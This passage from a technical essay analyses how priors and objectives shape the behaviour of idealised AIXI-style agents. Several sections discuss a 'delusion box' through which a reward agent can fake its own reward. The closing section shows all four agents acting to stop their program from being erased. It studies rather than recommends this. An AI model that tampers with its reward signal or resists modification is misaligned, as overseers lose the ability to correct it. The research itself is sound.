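Suppose the reward agent is unsure whether the box works and would lose one step's reward by trying a broken one. By the earlier rule for a one-step trial, it should try the box if it assigns a probability above 2/7, or about 29%, to the box working. An agent that assigns 25% therefore pulls the lever all its life, while one that assigns 35% tries the box.

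The other agents' behaviour depends just as much on their beliefs. If Shannon-KSA could predict the die's rolls, it would get no value from them and would open the doors. If the model-based agent believed that the lever powered the lamp, it would pull the lever, as an honest reward agent would.

Aslanides and colleagues saw similar effects in their mazes. Their reward agent explored more and collected more reward when it had to learn the maze tile by tile than when it knew everything but the location of a single dispenser. With the simpler model, the agent became certain as soon as it found a dispenser and stayed there, but when it learned tile by tile, it sometimes left to look for a better one. They also tested an agent that acts on the simplest hypothesis it hasn't yet refuted. In mazes where the dispenser always gave a reward, this agent did much better than one with uniform beliefs,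 because their program treated locations close to the starting point as simplest. The agent with uniform beliefs often searched deep in the maze before it had checked the nearby tiles.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes a case in which different hypotheses turn defection into cooperation. Two identical copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each copy a reward of 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. An agent that treats its policy as separate from the world does better by defecting, whatever the other copy does. If its hypotheses also cover its own behaviour, it can treat its choice as evidence about the copy's choice. When it expects the copy to match it with probability $p$, cooperating has an expected reward of $3p$ and defecting has one of $5 - 4p$, so it cooperates if $p$ is above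 5/7. The two kinds of agent want the same reward, but they differ both in their hypotheses and in whether they count their own choices as evidence.

### Dogmatic priors

In pure prediction, these differences largely disappear as evidence accumulates, because changing the universal machine adds at most a constant number of errors when the predictor faces a computable sequence. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that AIXI has no such guarantee.

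Their proof starts with any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish, and any universal mixture $\xi$. They define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. If the agent ever deviates, $\nu$ gives a reward of 0 forever, which they call "hell". They then build a new mixture,

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The new mixture is still universal, since $\xi$ contributes some weight to every computable environment.

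While the agent follows $\pi$, both parts of the mixture make the same predictions, so no percept can change their relative weights. These remain $\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$ for $\nu$ and $\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$ for $\xi$. Measure value as a share of the highest possible discounted reward. Any deviation leads to hell under $\nu$ and is worth at most 1 under $\xi$, so its value is at most

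$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1 < \varepsilon.$$

As long as the value of $\pi$ under $\xi$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, following $\pi$ is the only optimal choice. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent assigns hell a probability of about 99% and will leave $\pi$ only if it expects less than 1% of the maximum by following it. If $\pi$ is "always pull the lever", the agent will pull the lever forever as long as it keeps yielding 0.8, even with a working delusion box beside it.

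A predictor sees the next symbol whether or not it guessed correctly, so it can recover from a bad prior. AIXI could learn that the threat of hell is false only by deviating from the policy its prior favours, but the threat gives it a reason not to deviate. Leike and Hutter give the example of a policy that correctly predicts every third bit of a sequence. With the matching dogmatic prior, AIXI follows this policy and gets a third of the bits right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

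Aslanides demonstrated this in AIXIjs. The agent starts with a 99% belief that the squares next to it are traps. The maze contains no traps, but the agent never moves, so it never finds out.

The prior influences behaviour even more when an agent has a finite lifetime. Leike and Hutter show that every policy, computable or not, is then the only optimal one under some universal prior. In the ten-step world, a reward agent could open the three doors or spend its life tending the lamp, depending on its prior. Someone who watched it for all ten steps without knowing its prior could not tell what it was trying to maximize.

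Another of their priors makes every policy equally good. Suppose the agent lives for ten steps and has two possible actions. The universal machine reads the first ten bits of each program as a key and swaps the agent's action at each step where the key has a 1. The prior gives all 1,024 keys equal weight, so the agent expects the same percepts whatever it does. Shannon-KSA would also be indifferent, since its utility depends only on these predictions. So would a KL-KSA whose hypotheses are deterministic programs, because its information gain then equals the Shannon utility.

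### Whether bad priors matter

It is hard to find a rule that excludes the machines behind these priors, which Leike and Hutter call unnatural. We could require that each machine be able to simulate an ordinary reference machine with few extra bits, but the dogmatic machine needs only 7 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Simulating the dogmatic machine on the reference machine takes a description of the reference machine, $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$, which is also fairly short if $\pi$ is simple. Any such rule also requires deciding which reference machine is natural. Markus Müller tried to settle this by looking for a stable distribution over machines that simulate one another, but no such distribution exists.

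A commenter on the LessWrong post *aixi can be arbitrarily bad* objects that an agent with a good prior would explore sensibly without special help. This is true by the agent's own standards, but the designer still has to find a good prior. The commenter adds that forcing an agent with a bad prior to explore for a while may not be enough. Some environments could behave normally during that period and become dangerous only later, so the agent would still guard against them.

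The choice of prior also affects what it means to call AIXI optimal. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring intelligence by average reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest score if it uses the same prior as the measure. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI with a dogmatic prior can come arbitrarily close to the lowest score, and that under some measures an agent that does nothing comes arbitrarily close to the highest. Their results suggest that machine intelligence has many possible endpoints, depending on the prior, even if all agents maximize reward. Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, describe universal AI as the theoretically well-understood endpoint.

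The results have exceptions. An agent that cares only about its next reward can't be deterred by the threat of hell later, and AIXI with this one-step horizon succeeds at sequence prediction. A Bayesian reward agent learns to act optimally if it considers only fully observable worlds in which no mistake is permanent, and if it becomes more far-sighted over time.

### Which results survive a change of prior

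The delusion-box argument holds under any prior that lets the reward agent become confident enough that the box will yield reward. A dogmatic prior in favour of honest work would keep the agent away from the box for as long as the work yielded more than $\varepsilon$. This prior would add little as a safety measure, because the designer would first have to write a complete policy for honest work, and could then run that policy without AIXI.

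The effect of a dogmatic belief also depends on the objective. Suppose all four agents start at the lever and believe with 99% probability that going anywhere else will leave them with blank observations, no reward and no way to tend the lamp.

- The reward agent expects 8 from staying and at most 0.1 from leaving, so it stays.
- KL-KSA expects to learn nothing by staying. If it goes to the corridor, it expects 0.08 bits from finding out whether the threat is real and another 0.03 from the doors, so it leaves.
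- Shannon-KSA expects 0.38 bits from going to the die, so it leaves too.
- Hibbard's model-based agent plans with only the most probable model, in which the lamp stays out whatever it does, so it is indifferent. A full Bayesian that cared about the lamp would leave for an expected utility of 0.1.

To keep KL-KSA in place, someone would have to threaten it with losing information, for example if it left the corridor. The threat would work only until KL-KSA had opened the last door. After that, even a 1% chance that the threat was false would give it a reason to leave.

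This is why the prior has less effect on KL-KSA's ability to learn about actions it does not take. Orseau and colleagues designed the agent for any countable set of environments and any prior over them that gives the true environment some weight. Leike adds that, with an infinite horizon, the agent's value may be infinite unless it discounts the future or its prior has finite entropy. The prior still affects what the agent studies first and how long it takes to learn, so the result does not guarantee anything about its early behaviour.

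Leike and Hutter point out that the average performance of BayesExp, the reward agent that explores in bursts, approaches the best possible no matter which universal machine defines its prior. AIXI has the same objective and can have the same prior, but it has no such guarantee.

For some agents, we can't fully separate the objective from the prior. A reward-seeking agent values a reward of 0.8 at 0.8 whatever it believes. Knowledge-seeking agents, however, have utility functions that contain their own probabilities, so changing the prior changes how much they value a given history. The prior also affects what Hibbard's agent values, because it helps select the model over which that agent's utility is defined.

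### The objection that every objective is a reward

Someone could accept these calculations and still deny that the agents differ in kind. A designer could put a module inside AIXI that computes information gain, or the state of a lamp, and call the result a reward. All four agents would then be reward maximizers with different reward functions.

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, a well-known idea in reinforcement learning, supports the objection. It holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximizing the expected total of a numerical signal that the agent receives. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts the hypothesis among the field's dogmas.

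Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They represent a goal as a set of preferences over probability distributions of histories. If the preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory, some utility function $u$ on histories represents them. We can then define the reward for each new step $t$ after history $h$ as the change in utility:

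$$r(t; h) = u(ht) - u(h).$$

When we add up these rewards, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the final history minus that of the empty one. The objection is therefore correct in the sense that any utility function on finite histories can be written as a total reward.

Some goals don't satisfy the axioms. For instance, if an agent maximizes one quantity while keeping the expected value of another above a limit, mixing two options with the same third option can reverse its preference between them. The four agents in the example all maximize expected utility, so they don't have this problem.

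The reward in this formula can depend on the whole history, whereas most work on reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest experience. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that no Markov reward can express some tasks. Suppose an agent visits two rooms, each with a left and a right button, and should press different buttons in the two rooms. "Left, right" and "right, left" are equally good. Under a Markov reward, the combined total for these two policies equals the combined total for "left, left" and "right, right", because both pairs use each button once in each room. At least one policy that presses the same button twice must therefore score as well as one that presses different buttons.

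Bowling and colleagues show that a Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, under which the utility of a step $t$ followed by a history $h$ has the form

$$u(th) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

KL-KSA does not satisfy the formula. Seeing either room alone is worth 1 bit. Seeing the first room and then the second is worth 2 bits, but seeing the first room twice is worth only 1. The formula would have to give both sequences the same value, since they begin with the same step and continue with histories that are each worth 1 bit on their own. A module that computed KL-KSA's reward would therefore have to keep track of what the agent already knew.

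### Where the signal is computed

The most important difference is where the module is and whether the agent can change the module's output. Bowling and colleagues distinguish between a signal the agent computes from its own observations and one an outside designer supplies. Both count as rewards in their theory, but a delusion box can affect them very differently.

Suppose a separate computer reads KL-KSA's history, calculates the information gain and sends the number to the agent through its sensors. The agent now maximizes the total of the numbers it receives. If it never uses the box, it receives a 1 for each door, as before. But it can program the box to show a 1 at every step, which gives a total of 10 instead of 3. The original KL-KSA gains nothing from this, because it calculates the information gain itself and the observations it programmed give it no information. The two agents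 have the same formula, prior and planner, but only the one that receives the number through its sensors uses the box.

The objection thus uses "reward" in two senses. If reward is whatever number an agent maximizes, every agent in Ring and Orseau's template is a reward agent, and the claim is true but can't be used to predict how any of them will behave. If reward is a number the agent receives from its environment, only one of the four is a reward agent.

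A defender of the objection could reply that every real module is hardware, which an agent might tamper with even if it is inside the agent's own casing. This is a serious problem for anyone building such a machine, but Everitt and colleagues' distinction between realistic and hedonistic agents applies wherever the hardware is. A realistic KL-KSA scores its plans with its current formula, so it would give a low score to a plan to make the module print large numbers, because the plan would teach it nothing, while a hedonistic one would give the same plan a high score.

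### What the agents still have in common

Different objectives can still lead to the same choice. Suppose something will erase the agent's program at the end of the first step, leaving one that does nothing useful, unless the agent spends that step locking a door. The reward agent expects a total of 9 if it locks the door and 1 if it doesn't. The corresponding totals are 27 and 3 bits for Shannon-KSA, 3 and 1 bits for KL-KSA, and 9 and 1 for the model-based agent, so all four lock the door.

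Whether an agent protects itself also depends on its beliefs, since none of the agents would use a lock it thought was broken. If the threat comes at the fourth step, after KL-KSA has opened all three doors, KL-KSA has no reason to protect itself, but the other three agents would still spend a step on the lock.
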